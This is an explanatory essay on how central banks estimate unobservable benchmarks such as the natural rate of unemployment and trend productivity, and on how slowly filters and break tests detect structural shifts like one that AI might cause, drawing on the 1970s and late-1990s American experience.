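# Could central banks detect an AI-driven break in inflation and unemployment?

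## What central banks estimate, and how their tools look for change

A central bank sets a country's short-term interest rate, usually to keep inflation low and steady. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, must also aim for maximum employment. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, raises the policy rate when it judges that spending is outpacing what the economy can produce, and cuts it when it judges that workers and machines are idle. Both judgements need a benchmark, such as the unemployment rate the economy can sustain, which nobody can measure directly. An unemployment rate of 4.5 percent is low if the sustainable rate is 5.5 percent, but high if it is 3.5 percent.

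The benchmarks also move as workforces age, bargaining power shifts and technologies spread. Such a shift can take years to tell apart from the normal ups and downs of the data, even if it looks obvious in hindsight. Williams (2026) called this "the recognition problem" in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, a speech he gave as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Artificial intelligence makes the problem pressing again because it could change productivity and the demand for labour at the same time, and perhaps fast. Central banks would have to recognise that change with methods built and calibrated on data from earlier decades.

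### The rates nobody can observe

The natural rate of unemployment, written u*, is the unemployment rate at which the labour market pushes inflation neither up nor down. It is above zero because some people are always between jobs. Slack is actual unemployment minus u*. When slack is negative, employers compete for scarce workers, wages rise faster, and prices tend to follow.

Economists often estimate u* from the behaviour of inflation and call the result the NAIRU, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment. Greenslade, Pierse and Saleheen (2003) distinguish the NAIRU from the natural rate in *A Kalman filter approach to estimating the UK NAIRU*, a Bank of England working paper. The natural rate depends on the structure of labour and product markets, while the NAIRU is the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation, so it can move for a time as the economy adjusts to past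 shocks. The two should converge in the long run.

The natural rate of interest, r*, is the inflation-adjusted short-term interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy once temporary shocks have passed. If the policy rate is 4 percent and inflation is 2 percent, the inflation-adjusted rate is 2 percent. That rate restrains the economy if r* is 1 percent and stimulates it if r* is 3 percent.

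Trend productivity growth is the lasting part of growth in output per hour. Total factor productivity growth, a related measure, is the output growth that growth in measured labour and capital doesn't account for. Besides affecting living standards, faster trend growth raises real interest rates in the long run, as Williams notes, so a central bank that misses a change in productivity will eventually misjudge r* too.

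A statistical office can count the unemployed, but it can't measure u* directly, because u* is the unemployment rate that would exist if the labour market were putting no pressure on inflation. r* is also hypothetical, since it describes an economy whose temporary shocks have all faded, and no real economy is ever in that state. The productivity trend is less hypothetical, but noise makes it hard to detect. According to Williams, year-over-year productivity growth in the United States has ranged from minus 2 percent to 7 percent, while the difference between the good eras (about 3 percent a year) and the poor ones (about 1½ percent) is only 1½ percentage points. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, put the standard deviation of annual productivity growth at roughly the size of the shifts that occurred in the early 1970s and the mid-1990s,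 so the noise in an ordinary year is about as large as the change an economist is looking for.

The figures also change after publication. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) compared Canada's first-published productivity growth rates with their later values. For growth over a single quarter, the revisions varied as much as the original estimates. Averaging growth over four years helped, but the revisions still varied more than half as much as the growth rates.

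### What a wrong estimate does to the interest rate

The cost of an error is easiest to see in a policy rule, a formula that turns a few economic readings into a suggested interest rate. The best known comes from the economist John Taylor, who showed in 1993 that a simple equation fitted American policy from 1987 to 1992 fairly well, according to the Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy*. With an inflation target of 2 percent it reads:

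policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which production exceeds what the economy can sustain. A common rule of thumb links it to unemployment: output gap = 2 × (u* − u), where u is the actual unemployment rate.

Suppose r* is 1 percent, inflation is 2, and unemployment and u* are both 4. The output gap is zero and the rule gives 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 3 percent. If the central bank wrongly believes that u* is 5, it computes an output gap of 2 × (5 − 4) = 2, adds half of that, and gets 4 percent, which is one point too high. An error in r* also changes the prescribed rate by the same amount as the error, because r* enters the formula directly. The two errors cancel if the bank sets u* a point too high and r* a point too low, and they add up if it sets both too high.

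The effect of an error in u* on the prescribed interest rate depends on the rule. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* lists a "balanced-approach" version with twice the weight on the output gap, under which the same one-point error moves the prescribed rate by two points. Committee members consult several such rules but follow none of them mechanically, partly because potential output, u* and the neutral rate (r*) are so hard to measure. Even a policymaker who uses no rule needs some view of u* and r* to judge whether policy is tight or loose, and an error in that view pushes the decision in the same direction as it would push a rule's prescription.

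### Structural breaks and cyclical swings

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or trend of economic series, or in the relationships between them. A cyclical swing reverses, as when firms lay people off because demand has fallen and hire again once it recovers. Unemployment figures can look identical while either is under way.

If unemployment in the last example rises from 4 percent to 6, the policy rate the rule gives depends on whether u* has risen too. If the rise is cyclical, u* is still 4, the output gap is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4, and the rule gives a policy rate of 1 percent. If the rise is structural (say, because the unemployed no longer have the skills that employers want) and u* has also risen to 6, the gap is zero and the policy rate stays at 3 percent. Policymakers who agree on the unemployment rate can therefore differ by two percentage points on the policy rate because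 they disagree about u*.

Detection means noticing that a series or a relationship has changed, while attribution means deciding whether the change is structural or cyclical and what caused it. Economists can agree that something changed and still disagree about why. Van Norden's survey of work on the American productivity acceleration of the 1990s describes one such disagreement. Several researchers found a break around 1995, but Ray Fair argued that late 1995 was merely a cyclical low point and that growth corrected for the cycle had hardly improved by 1999.

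Formal methods for finding such changes fall into three families. In filters, a hidden quantity can drift a little every quarter. In regime-switching models, it can jump between a few fixed states. Break tests compare the data before and after a given date.

### Filters

The Kalman filter updates an estimate of a hidden quantity by a fraction of each new forecast error. For trend productivity growth, Edge and colleagues begin with two assumptions. Measured growth each period equals the trend plus noise, and the trend equals last period's trend plus a small random shock. From these follows an updating rule of one line:

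new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the forecast error, because the old estimate was also the forecast. The fraction λ is the gain. Its value comes from the signal-to-noise ratio φ, which is the variance of the shocks to the trend divided by the variance of the noise:

λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

If the trend rarely moves and the data are noisy, φ is small and so is the gain. A gain of 0.05 a quarter corresponds to a φ of about 0.0026, so a typical shock to the trend is about a twentieth the size of a typical bit of noise.

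If the trend jumps permanently and we ignore noise, the estimate closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each quarter, so the fraction left after n quarters is 0.95 to the power n. After 13 quarters, that fraction is 0.51. The estimate therefore takes a little over three years to reflect half of the shift, and about eleven years to reflect nine-tenths of it. The table shows this for a trend that jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent, roughly the difference between a poor era and a good one in the American record.

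| Quarters after the shift | Share recognised, gain of 0.03 | Share recognised, gain of 0.05 | Estimated trend, gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 19% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 22% | 34% | 2.0% |
| 13 | 33% | 49% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 46% | 64% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 70% | 87% | 2.8% |

The gain of 0.05 is an assumption for the arithmetic, but it is within the range of published values. Edge and colleagues cite an estimate by James Stock and Mark Watson that implies 0.03 a quarter, convert it to 0.115 a year for their own annual data, and also try 0.22 a year. A quarterly gain of 0.05 compounds to about 0.19 a year, towards the upper end of that range. With Stock and Watson's figure, recognising half of a change takes nearly six years.

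A higher gain makes the filter respond faster to real shifts, but it also makes it respond just as quickly to noise. When Edge and colleagues ran their filter at a gain of 0.22 on the data available at the time, the estimates fluctuated more than economists' published forecasts, whereas a gain near 0.1 matched those forecasts well. They also point out that the published gains come from revised data. First-release figures contain additional measurement error, so the right gain for real-time use is probably lower still.

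The gain is poorly known. The 90 percent confidence interval around one published estimate includes zero, and a gain of zero would mean the trend never moves.

### A Phillips curve with a drifting u*

To estimate u* in this way, an economist needs something observable that depends on it. Inflation serves, by way of the Phillips curve, an equation linking inflation to slack, expected inflation and supply shocks. A simple version has two lines:

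change in inflation = −β × (u − u*) + γ × z + ε

u* = last quarter's u* + η

The first line uses last quarter's inflation as expected inflation, so only the change in inflation appears. β is the strength of slack's effect, z is a supply shock such as a jump in oil prices, γ is the effect of that shock, and ε is noise. The second line lets u* drift by a small random amount η each quarter.

Suppose unemployment is 4 percent, the current estimate of u* is 5, β is 0.4, and there is no supply shock. Unemployment is a point below the estimated u*, so the equation predicts that inflation will rise by 0.4 points. If inflation stays the same instead, the forecast error is −0.4. Within the model, that error could come from random variation this quarter (ε) or from a u* below 5. To explain the whole error, u* would have to be 4. The filter divides the error between the two explanations according to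 the signal-to-noise ratio. If it assigns a tenth to u*, the estimate falls from 5 to 4.9, and the predicted rise for next quarter is slightly smaller. A long run of such errors brings the estimate down, while inflation that is repeatedly above the prediction pushes it up.

The estimated NAIRU depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio the economist chooses. Greenslade and colleagues explain that estimating the model without restricting this ratio produces a NAIRU that jumps from quarter to quarter, while setting it to zero produces a constant. They choose 0.16, one of the higher values in earlier American work, and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The resulting estimates have wide margins of error.

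Supply shocks can also be mistaken for a change in u*. In Britain, import prices fell after the pound appreciated, which lowered inflation in the Bank of England model by almost a percentage point from 1997 to early 2000. An economist who left import prices out of the equation would have attributed the lower inflation to the labour market and estimated a lower NAIRU for much of that period.

The slope of the Phillips curve, β, is a further difficulty. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) lists half a dozen studies with evidence that the curve has flattened or otherwise changed. This is still disputed, and *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) reviews other work that uses data on American states and finds that the slope was already small before the supposed flattening. Either way, a small slope makes it harder for the filter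 to detect a change in u*. With β at 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in u* produces an inflation surprise of only a tenth of a point, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A fall in u* and a fall in β would also look alike, because after either one inflation would fail to rise when unemployment is low.

Charts of past NAIRUs make the method look better than it was at the time. Greenslade and colleagues show "smoothed" estimates, in which the figure for 1985 draws on data up to 2000. A policymaker in 1985 would have had only a "filtered" estimate, which uses the data available at the time. Economists estimate r* with similar filters, and the best-known example is the model of Thomas Laubach and John Williams.

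### Regime-switching models

A regime-switching model estimates the probability that the economy is in each of a few states. Models of productivity usually have two, high growth and low growth. Each state has an average growth rate and a spread around it, and each period there is a small chance that the economy switches from one state to the other.

The model updates the probability of the high state in two steps. First it adjusts last period's probability for the chance of a switch. Then it calculates how likely the new figure would be in each state and applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on the high state by the ratio of the two likelihoods. This shifts the probability towards the state in which the new figure is more likely.

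Suppose, for illustration, that growth averages 3 percent in the high state and 1.5 percent in the low one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both and a 5 percent chance of switching each year. The model starts with a 5 percent probability on the high state. A year of 3 percent growth is about 1.65 times as likely in the high state as in the low one. After one such year, the probability of the high state is 15 percent, and further years at 3 percent raise it to 27, 41 and then 54 percent. The high state therefore becomes more likely than the low one only in the fourth year. If growth in the first year were 4.5 percent instead, a reading about 4.5 times as likely in the high state, the probability would rise to 32 percent that year. Growth of 2.25 percent, halfway between the two averages, is equally likely in both states and so gives no information about which one the economy is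 in.

James Kahn and Robert Rich built the best-known American model of this type. It combines productivity with several other series, which they argue give a stronger signal together, and they estimated that it would have detected the acceleration of the 1990s within about six quarters. The model was less reliable later, as van Norden recounts. In September 2006, its estimated probability that the economy had been in the low-growth state in the first quarter of that year was well under 10 percent. By December 2008, the estimate for that same quarter had risen to well over 95 percent, and by March 2010 it had fallen to under 60 percent.

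Van Norden also objects that the model treats any departure from the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s as a return to the pattern of the 1960s. Because its two states are estimated from past data, the model can at most classify an unprecedented acceleration, such as one AI might cause, as "high" growth. It would assign that state a probability near one and still understate the growth rate.

### Break tests

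A break test starts from the hypothesis that nothing has changed and measures how badly the data fit it. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test dates from 1975. The analyst fits a model to the early data, forecasts the next observation, records the error, adds that observation to the sample, and repeats to the end. The analyst then puts the errors on a common scale and keeps a running total. As long as the relationship holds, positive and negative errors offset each other and the total stays near zero. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign, and the total drifts until it leaves a band that it would rarely leave by chance. A break near the end of the sample is harder to detect because few errors follow it. The manual for the statistics program Stata cites simulations in which a variant that uses errors from a single fit to the whole sample detects late breaks better than the standard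 test, but early breaks less well.

Another approach is to split the sample. The Chow test, from 1960, requires the analyst to name the date of the suspected break. It fits the model separately before and after that date and measures how much this reduces the squared errors compared with a single fit to the whole sample. The Andrews test, from 1993, handles an unknown date by running this comparison at every date in the middle of the sample and keeping the largest result. The largest of many results tends to be large by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold. In an example from Hansen's 2012 lecture slides, *Structural Breaks*, the 1 percent threshold is 26.7, compared with about 18.5 for a date fixed in advance.

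Bai and Perron's 1998 method extends the search to several breaks. The analyst tests no break against one, then one against two, and continues until a test finds no further break. Boldea and Hall write that analysts usually allow at most five breaks and require each segment to cover at least 15 percent of the sample. They also use a 1 percent significance level at each step, to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole sequence within 5 percent.

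Hansen's example also shows how uncertain the results can be. He tested a forecasting equation for American GDP on data from 1960 to 2011 and got a statistic of 27, just over the 1 percent threshold. When he replaced the textbook threshold with one simulated for a sample of that size, the p-value (the probability of so large a result with no break at all) rose from 0.008 to 0.106, and the finding was no longer significant. The estimated break date was the end of 1980, with a 90 percent interval of 1979 to 1982 by one method and 1981 to 2011 by a more cautious one. A test for a change in the volatility of the same series, by contrast, found a clear break in the second half of 1983. Even with thirty years of hindsight, tests often miss modest changes in a relationship, though they do detect large changes in noisy series.

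For a central bank, the harder limit is testing for breaks near the end of the sample. The model must be fitted separately to the data before and after each possible break date, so the standard recommendation is to exclude dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample. With quarterly data from 1960 to 2026, this rules out testing for any break after about 2016, and so excludes the whole period in which generative AI has existed. Excluding fewer dates produces more false alarms. In van Norden's simulations with no break, a test with a nominal 1 percent error rate detected one 2.3 percent of the time when the excluded margin was reduced to 5 percent. Using a shorter sample does not help either, because it adds no observations after the break.

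Andrews proposed a different test in 2003. It compares the size of the errors in the last few quarters with the size of those in every earlier stretch of the same length. Van Norden simulated how long the test would take to detect a rise in Canadian trend productivity growth from 1.4 percent a year. For an even chance of detection at the 5 percent level, the analyst would need about five years of data if trend growth rose by half, about six quarters if it doubled, and less than a year if it tripled. These figures are optimistic because the simulated analyst always tested the correct date. Even so, a very large break would probably be detected quickly. But the test reacts to any run of unusually large errors, including one caused by higher volatility with no change in the trend.

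When van Norden ran the test on the data as originally published from 1990 to 2009, most of the apparent breaks were during recessions, when a cyclical swing is easiest to mistake for a structural change. The breaks also tended to disappear. For example, strong evidence of a change in early 1999 lasted until a revision of Canadian GDP in May 2002 removed it. In other years, mostly in the 1990s, revisions created evidence of breaks that was absent from the first releases.

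Repeating a break test each time new data arrive raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level would give at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. The true figure is lower for successive quarterly tests because they share most of their data, but Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) showed that an ordinary break test, repeated indefinitely, will signal a nonexistent break with probability one. They proposed a monitoring version of the CUSUM test that controls the overall false alarm rate. This control slows detection, but monitoring several series together may recover some of the lost speed. In *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England paper, Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009) found in simulations that when series break at the same time, monitoring them jointly generally works better than monitoring a single series.

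### What central banks run now

Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* reports that time-series and semi-structural models were still the choice for forecasting in a 2026 survey with 31 respondents. Time-series models extrapolate from past patterns. Semi-structural models add a few relationships from economic theory, such as the Phillips curve above, and often use a Kalman filter to estimate the hidden rates. Some banks also maintain a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives the whole economy's behaviour from the choices of households and firms. Williams used the New York Fed's DSGE model to simulate a productivity surge.

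Most economics departments in the survey now use machine learning or AI alongside these. The newer methods mainly improve prediction. Agyekum compared six kinds of model on Canadian inflation from 2012 to April 2026. A simple time-series model was the most accurate one month ahead, but at six and twelve months, two machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees cut the typical error by 30 to 75 percent. No model was best in every period. The tree-based models relied mostly on past inflation and made little use of unemployment except at the extreme levels of the pandemic. They also contain no u*, so a policymaker who wants a figure for slack still needs, in practice, a filter and a Phillips curve.

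## The 1970s: a productivity slowdown recognised years late

American output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year until the mid-1960s, but by only about 1½ percent a year in the 1970s. At the start of the decade, officials put the natural rate of unemployment, u*, at 4 percent, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) later estimated that it had been about 6 percent. Inflation began to climb in the late 1960s and worsened through the 1970s, a period economists call the Great Inflation. The government published its estimates of the economy's capacity throughout this period, so researchers can compare policymakers' views at the time with later data.

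### What officials believed, and when they changed their minds

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, produced the official estimates of potential output, the amount the economy can sustainably produce. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, traced how those estimates changed. The Council assumed that potential output grew by 4 percent a year until the end of 1969, and raised the figure to 4.3 percent in 1970. That seemed reasonable, because actual growth had averaged 4.2 percent from 1950 to 1969 and economists thought it had recently picked up. Actual growth then averaged 2.8 percent from 1970 to 1998. The Council cut its figure to 4 percent in 1974, 3.75 in 1976, 3.5 in 1977 and 3 in 1979, but its estimates lagged behind the decline shown in later data throughout the decade.

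Few economists objected at first. Peter Clark, who worked on the Council's estimates, wrote in 1979 that research from 1964 to 1974 had used various methods but produced results close to the Council's or higher. The inflation of 1973 upset this agreement. Prices rose faster while unemployment was well above 4 percent and output, on the official figures, was well below potential. In January 1974, about five years after the slowdown began, the Council lowered its estimates of both the level and the growth of potential output, and acknowledged that it was less certain of them.

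Economists took longer to identify the cause. The energy crisis and the recession of 1974 and early 1975 had pushed output down, and economists could not tell how much of the fall would reverse. The Council began a major re-estimation of potential output in 1976, and in January 1977 it cut its estimate for 1976 by about 4 percent. According to Edge and colleagues, academic economists did not begin to agree that productivity had slowed until the late 1970s.

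### The output gaps policymakers saw

Orphanides rebuilt the output gap for each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, using only figures the government had published by that quarter. Compared with estimates made in 1999, the real-time gaps overstated idle capacity throughout the period. The error was about two percentage points in 1969 and more than ten by 1975. As much as five points of the 1975 error came from first estimates of actual output that were too low. The rest came from estimates of potential output that were too high.

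The mistaken estimate of u* accounts for much of that excess. Economists at the time assumed that each point of unemployment above u* meant output was about 3 percent below potential, so an estimate of u* that was two points too low would make their estimate of potential output about 6 percent too high.

Using revised data, Taylor had argued that the Taylor rule would have prescribed much higher interest rates than the Federal Reserve set in the 1970s, and so might have prevented the inflation. When Orphanides applied the rule to the data available at the time, it prescribed rates close to the actual ones. Errors in the output gap alone lowered the prescribed rate by at least one percentage point and at times by more than five.

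Policymakers did use these gaps. On 18 August 1970 the Federal Open Market Committee was evenly split over whether to ease policy further. Inflation was above 4 percent, but one governor pointed out that the staff forecast implied an output gap of 5.5 to 6 percent by the second quarter of 1971, a gap he considered unsatisfactory. The committee eased, with three members dissenting.

A lasting error of this kind can raise inflation a lot. Suppose output is at its true potential, but the central bank believes it is 6 percent below. The Taylor rule then lowers the policy rate by half the perceived shortfall, or 3 points. This keeps the inflation-adjusted rate below r*, so inflation rises until the rule's response to it adds the 3 points back. By then inflation is 6 points above target, or 8 percent if the target is 2 percent.

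Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, repeated the exercise using the Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts and unemployment instead of output. The staff's inflation forecasts were about a percentage point too low on average, while its unemployment forecasts were right on average. Underestimating the natural rate of unemployment, u*, by one point had the same effect on policy as raising the inflation target by three points. The estimate of u* is the weak part of this version, because Orphanides could not reconstruct what officials believed about it from year to year and used the average of past unemployment rates instead.

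### Other explanations of the Great Inflation

*The quest for prosperity without inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) identifies misjudged capacity as "the primary underlying cause" of the inflation. Two of the policymakers responsible gave partly similar explanations. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the decade, later cited the rise in the natural rate of unemployment and the productivity slowdown as major factors. Herbert Stein, a member and then chairman of Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, called the belief in a 4 percent natural rate the Council's "most serious error".

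Other economists put more blame on the conduct of policy. In a paper for a 2008 conference, Levin and Taylor dispute that mismeasured output gaps explain the Great Inflation. They describe a stop-start policy that followed no single rule through the period. If so, the close fit of a real-time Taylor rule may be partly a coincidence. The official gaps also overstate how wrong policymakers were by the middle of the decade. In the discussion of Levin and Taylor's paper, Orphanides said that the Council already knew in 1975 that its estimates were poor. In 1976 the Federal Reserve kept its rate about two points above the rate the rule gave with the published gap. The rule would have given that higher rate with the corrected gap of January 1977.

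Romer (2005) blames mistaken ideas about how inflation works. In her account, officials under Nixon and Burns thought tight money and unemployment did little to reduce inflation, so they stimulated the economy and relied on wage and price controls. Their views improved in the mid-1970s, and inflation fell after the 1973–75 recession. Under President Carter and G. William Miller, Burns's successor, officials returned to the old view and lowered their estimates of the natural rate. In Phillips curve terms, these officials were wrong about β, the effect of slack on inflation, as well as about u*. Because they thought slack hardly mattered, a better estimate of u* would have done little to change their minds.

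Political accounts point to Nixon's pressure on Burns for easy money before the 1972 election. The reconstruction cannot rule this out, but it shows that a central bank under no pressure could have set similar rates. The Council may also have been optimistic to help the president, but Clark observed that outside researchers got much the same results, which makes this less likely.

Oil is the other rival explanation. Robert Gordon's *Postwar Macroeconomics*, a history of 1947 to 1979, treats supply shocks as a major destabilising force from 1973 onwards. These shocks cannot explain the earlier rise in inflation, which was above 4 percent three years before the oil producers' first big price increase. Officials could also overstate the shocks' role. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech he gave as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St.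 Louis, Musalem (2026) said that policymakers in the 1970s overestimated productivity growth and also blamed inflation on oil and other non-monetary forces.

*Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations* (Orphanides and Williams, 2009) provides the most useful test of how these causes combined. It uses a small estimated model of the American economy to simulate how different policies would have performed. It finds evidence of both the supply shocks and the misjudged natural rate, but concludes that these "alone cannot account for" the Great Inflation. In the simulations, a central bank that knew u* could have stabilised both inflation and unemployment reasonably well despite the shocks. With realistic errors about u*, the same policy would have let inflation expectations drift, and the bank could have prevented this only by giving fairly little weight to stabilising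 unemployment. The damage therefore came from combining a bad estimate with a policy that relied on it heavily. I would put more weight on this result than on the earlier claim of a primary cause, particularly as Orphanides is an author of both.

### Real-time output gaps after the 1970s

The 1970s could have been an unusually bad decade for estimating capacity. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight standard methods of separating output into a trend and a cycle on American data for 1966 to 1997. For each quarter, they compared the output gap each method estimated from the data available at the time with the gap it estimated from the data available in early 2000.

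To find out where the revisions came from, they also made an intermediate estimate. It used the revised data but, like a real-time estimate, stopped at the quarter in question. The difference between the real-time and intermediate estimates comes from data revisions, and the rest of the difference from the final estimate comes from hindsight, or seeing what output did next. The table gives the results for the four simplest methods, in percentage points except for the last column. The typical revisions are root mean squares, so the two parts do not add up to the total.

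| Method | Typical size of final gap | Typical total revision | Part from data revisions | Part from hindsight | Real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 49% |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 22% |
| Curved (quadratic) trend | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 35% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter (a smoothly varying trend) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 41% |

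For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. With every method in the table, hindsight contributed more to the revisions than changes to the data did, so perfect statistics would not have solved the problem. When output falls 3 percent below its old trend, either the economy has slack or the trend has dropped. If output recovers over the next two years, it was slack; otherwise, the analyst lowers the trend, including for the period of the original fall. Policymakers have to set interest rates before they have that evidence.

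Using inflation data didn't improve the real-time estimates, even though a Phillips curve should reveal whether the economy has slack. Adding a Phillips curve to one of the models raised its typical revision from 2.8 points to 4.0, largely because the extra coefficients were hard to estimate from the data available.

The method with the known break did best, with the wrong sign in only 22 percent of quarters. But Orphanides and van Norden gave it the date of the break, and let it use that date only from 1977 because they judged that analysts could not reasonably have adopted it sooner. They reached similar conclusions when they used Bai–Perron tests to estimate when an analyst could have detected the change. Knowing about a break improves estimates of slack, but in this case the knowledge came about three years late.

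Federal Reserve staff, who add judgement to their models, had the same difficulty. The typical revision to their output gap estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s was 2.8 points, larger than the typical gap. More recent estimates at first seemed more reliable, but *The Federal Reserve's output gap* later found much less improvement once it included revisions made after the global financial crisis, with revisions still as large as the gap.

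### How slowly forecasters learn

Forecasts of trend productivity growth show more directly how long recognition takes. Edge and colleagues collected the Council's published estimates from the 1970s and compared them with estimates from a Kalman filter that used only the productivity data available each January. Their preferred gain was 0.115 a year, and the table also shows a faster version. The table's figures are in percent a year. The Council's estimates cover the whole economy, while the filter's exclude farms and government, so the changes are more comparable than the levels.

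| Start of year | Council's estimate | Filter, gain of 0.115 | Filter, gain of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1971 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1973 | none published | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1975 | none published | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1977 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1979 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Over the decade, the Council lowered its estimate by 1.3 points, and the slower filter's estimate fell by 1.2. The Council had made only about half of its reduction by 1977 and made nearly all of the rest in 1979. The two estimates match only loosely in the middle years, when the Council changed its figure occasionally and the filter's estimate changed every year.

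Forecasters were about as slow to recognise the acceleration of the mid-1990s. The average forecast of long-run productivity growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, was 1.6 percent in early 1995 and only 1.7 percent in early 1999, then jumped to 2.4 percent in 2000. The CBO's estimate rose from 1.3 to 1.8 to 2.3 percent on the same dates. The filter followed the survey's turning points closely, including small dips in 1997 and 2002.

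Misleading data caused part of this delay. Figures published in January 1997 showed productivity growth of 0.7 percent in 1996, but two years later the figure for 1996 had been revised to 2.5 percent. Revisions therefore mattered more in this case than they did for most output gaps. But the filter would have been slow even with better data. When Edge and colleagues ran it on revised figures, its estimate started higher but rose by only 0.2 percentage points between 1995 and 2000.

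Productivity slowed again in the mid-2000s, and Williams notes that professional forecasters again took several years to recognise it fully. He also extends the comparison between the filter and the survey to the present. The filter is more than twenty years old, and it has continued to match the survey on data that did not exist when it was built. Forecasters use far more information than past productivity, but their long-run forecasts have moved much as if they were based on past productivity alone.

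Households and firms seem to learn slowly too. If everyone recognised a lasting acceleration in productivity at once, standard economic models predict that hours worked and investment would fall at first, because people would feel richer and interest rates would rise. Edge and colleagues found that when people learn at a gain of 0.115, the same kind of model produces a long boom after productivity accelerates and a slump after it slows. This is closer to what happened in the 1990s and 1970s respectively, but the evidence is indirect because much else affected the economy in both decades.

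### Why slow recognition can be correct

The estimate from the faster filter in the table had fallen to 1.9 percent by January 1971, and a policymaker who trusted it would have been years ahead of the Council. This early warning was right, but two years later, just before the inflation of 1973, the estimate was back at 2.8 percent, higher than where it started. It then fell to 1.3 percent during the recession and recovered to 1.9 percent by 1977.

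A filter that responds faster to real shifts also responds more to noise. If ordinary noise in annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a filter's estimate varies around an unchanging trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(λ/(2 − λ)), where λ is the gain. At a gain of 0.115, that is about 0.4 points. At a gain of 0.5, the estimate would reflect half of a real shift within a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.9 points, more than half the difference between a good productivity era and a poor one. Someone using the faster filter would often mistake noise for a new era. Since real shifts come only once every decade or more, most of these signals would be false, and the slower filter makes smaller errors on average.

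A central bank can be right to revise its estimate of trend growth slowly and still make very large errors about slack. The output gap depends on the level of potential output, so even modest errors in estimated growth add up. If a central bank overstates potential growth by one percentage point a year, its estimate of potential output will be about 5 percent too high after five years, unless it also corrects the level.

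The argument for patience also depends on the size of the shift. In the 1970s, trend growth fell by about as much as the noise in a single year. A shift of 4.5 points would be three times the noise and would stand out quickly, but a filter with a gain of 0.115 would raise its estimate by only about half a point in the first year. A gain calibrated on the post-war record would be too low for a change that large.

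## The late 1990s: low unemployment without rising inflation

In the second half of the 1990s, American policymakers underestimated how fast the economy could grow and overestimated u*, the reverse of the errors of the 1970s. Unemployment fell from 5.6 percent in 1995 to 4.0 percent in 2000, well below most published estimates of the NAIRU. Yet core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, was lower in 1999 than in 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suspected as early as 1996 that faster productivity growth was the reason, although official figures at the time showed productivity hardly growing.

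### The record from 1995 to 2000

The policy rate was 6 percent in early 1995, after a year of increases. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the Federal Open Market Committee then cut it in three steps to 5.25 percent because forecasters expected growth to slow sharply. By the second half of 1996 unemployment was falling again, and a substantial minority of the committee wanted to raise the rate, but Greenspan persuaded the committee to wait.

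The unemployment and inflation figures in the table come from CEPR's *FedWatch*, an article from a Washington research group. All figures are in percent.

| Year | Unemployment | Unemployment as the CBO projected it in 1996 | Core consumer price inflation | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 6, then cuts |
| 1996 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 5.25 from early in the year |
| 1997 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 from March |
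| 1998 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 5.5, then 4.75 late in the year |
| 1999 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.75, then increases from June |

The increases continued until the rate reached 6.5 percent in May 2000. Overall inflation rose a little in 1999 and 2000, but CEPR attributes almost all of the increase to a jump in world oil prices.

Initial data showed four-quarter growth in output per hour falling from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later, but revised data show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent over the same period. If a filter with an annual gain of 0.115 had started with an estimate of 1.5 percent for trend growth, the initial 1996 figure would have lowered that estimate to about 1.4 percent, while the revised figure would have raised it to about 1.6 percent.

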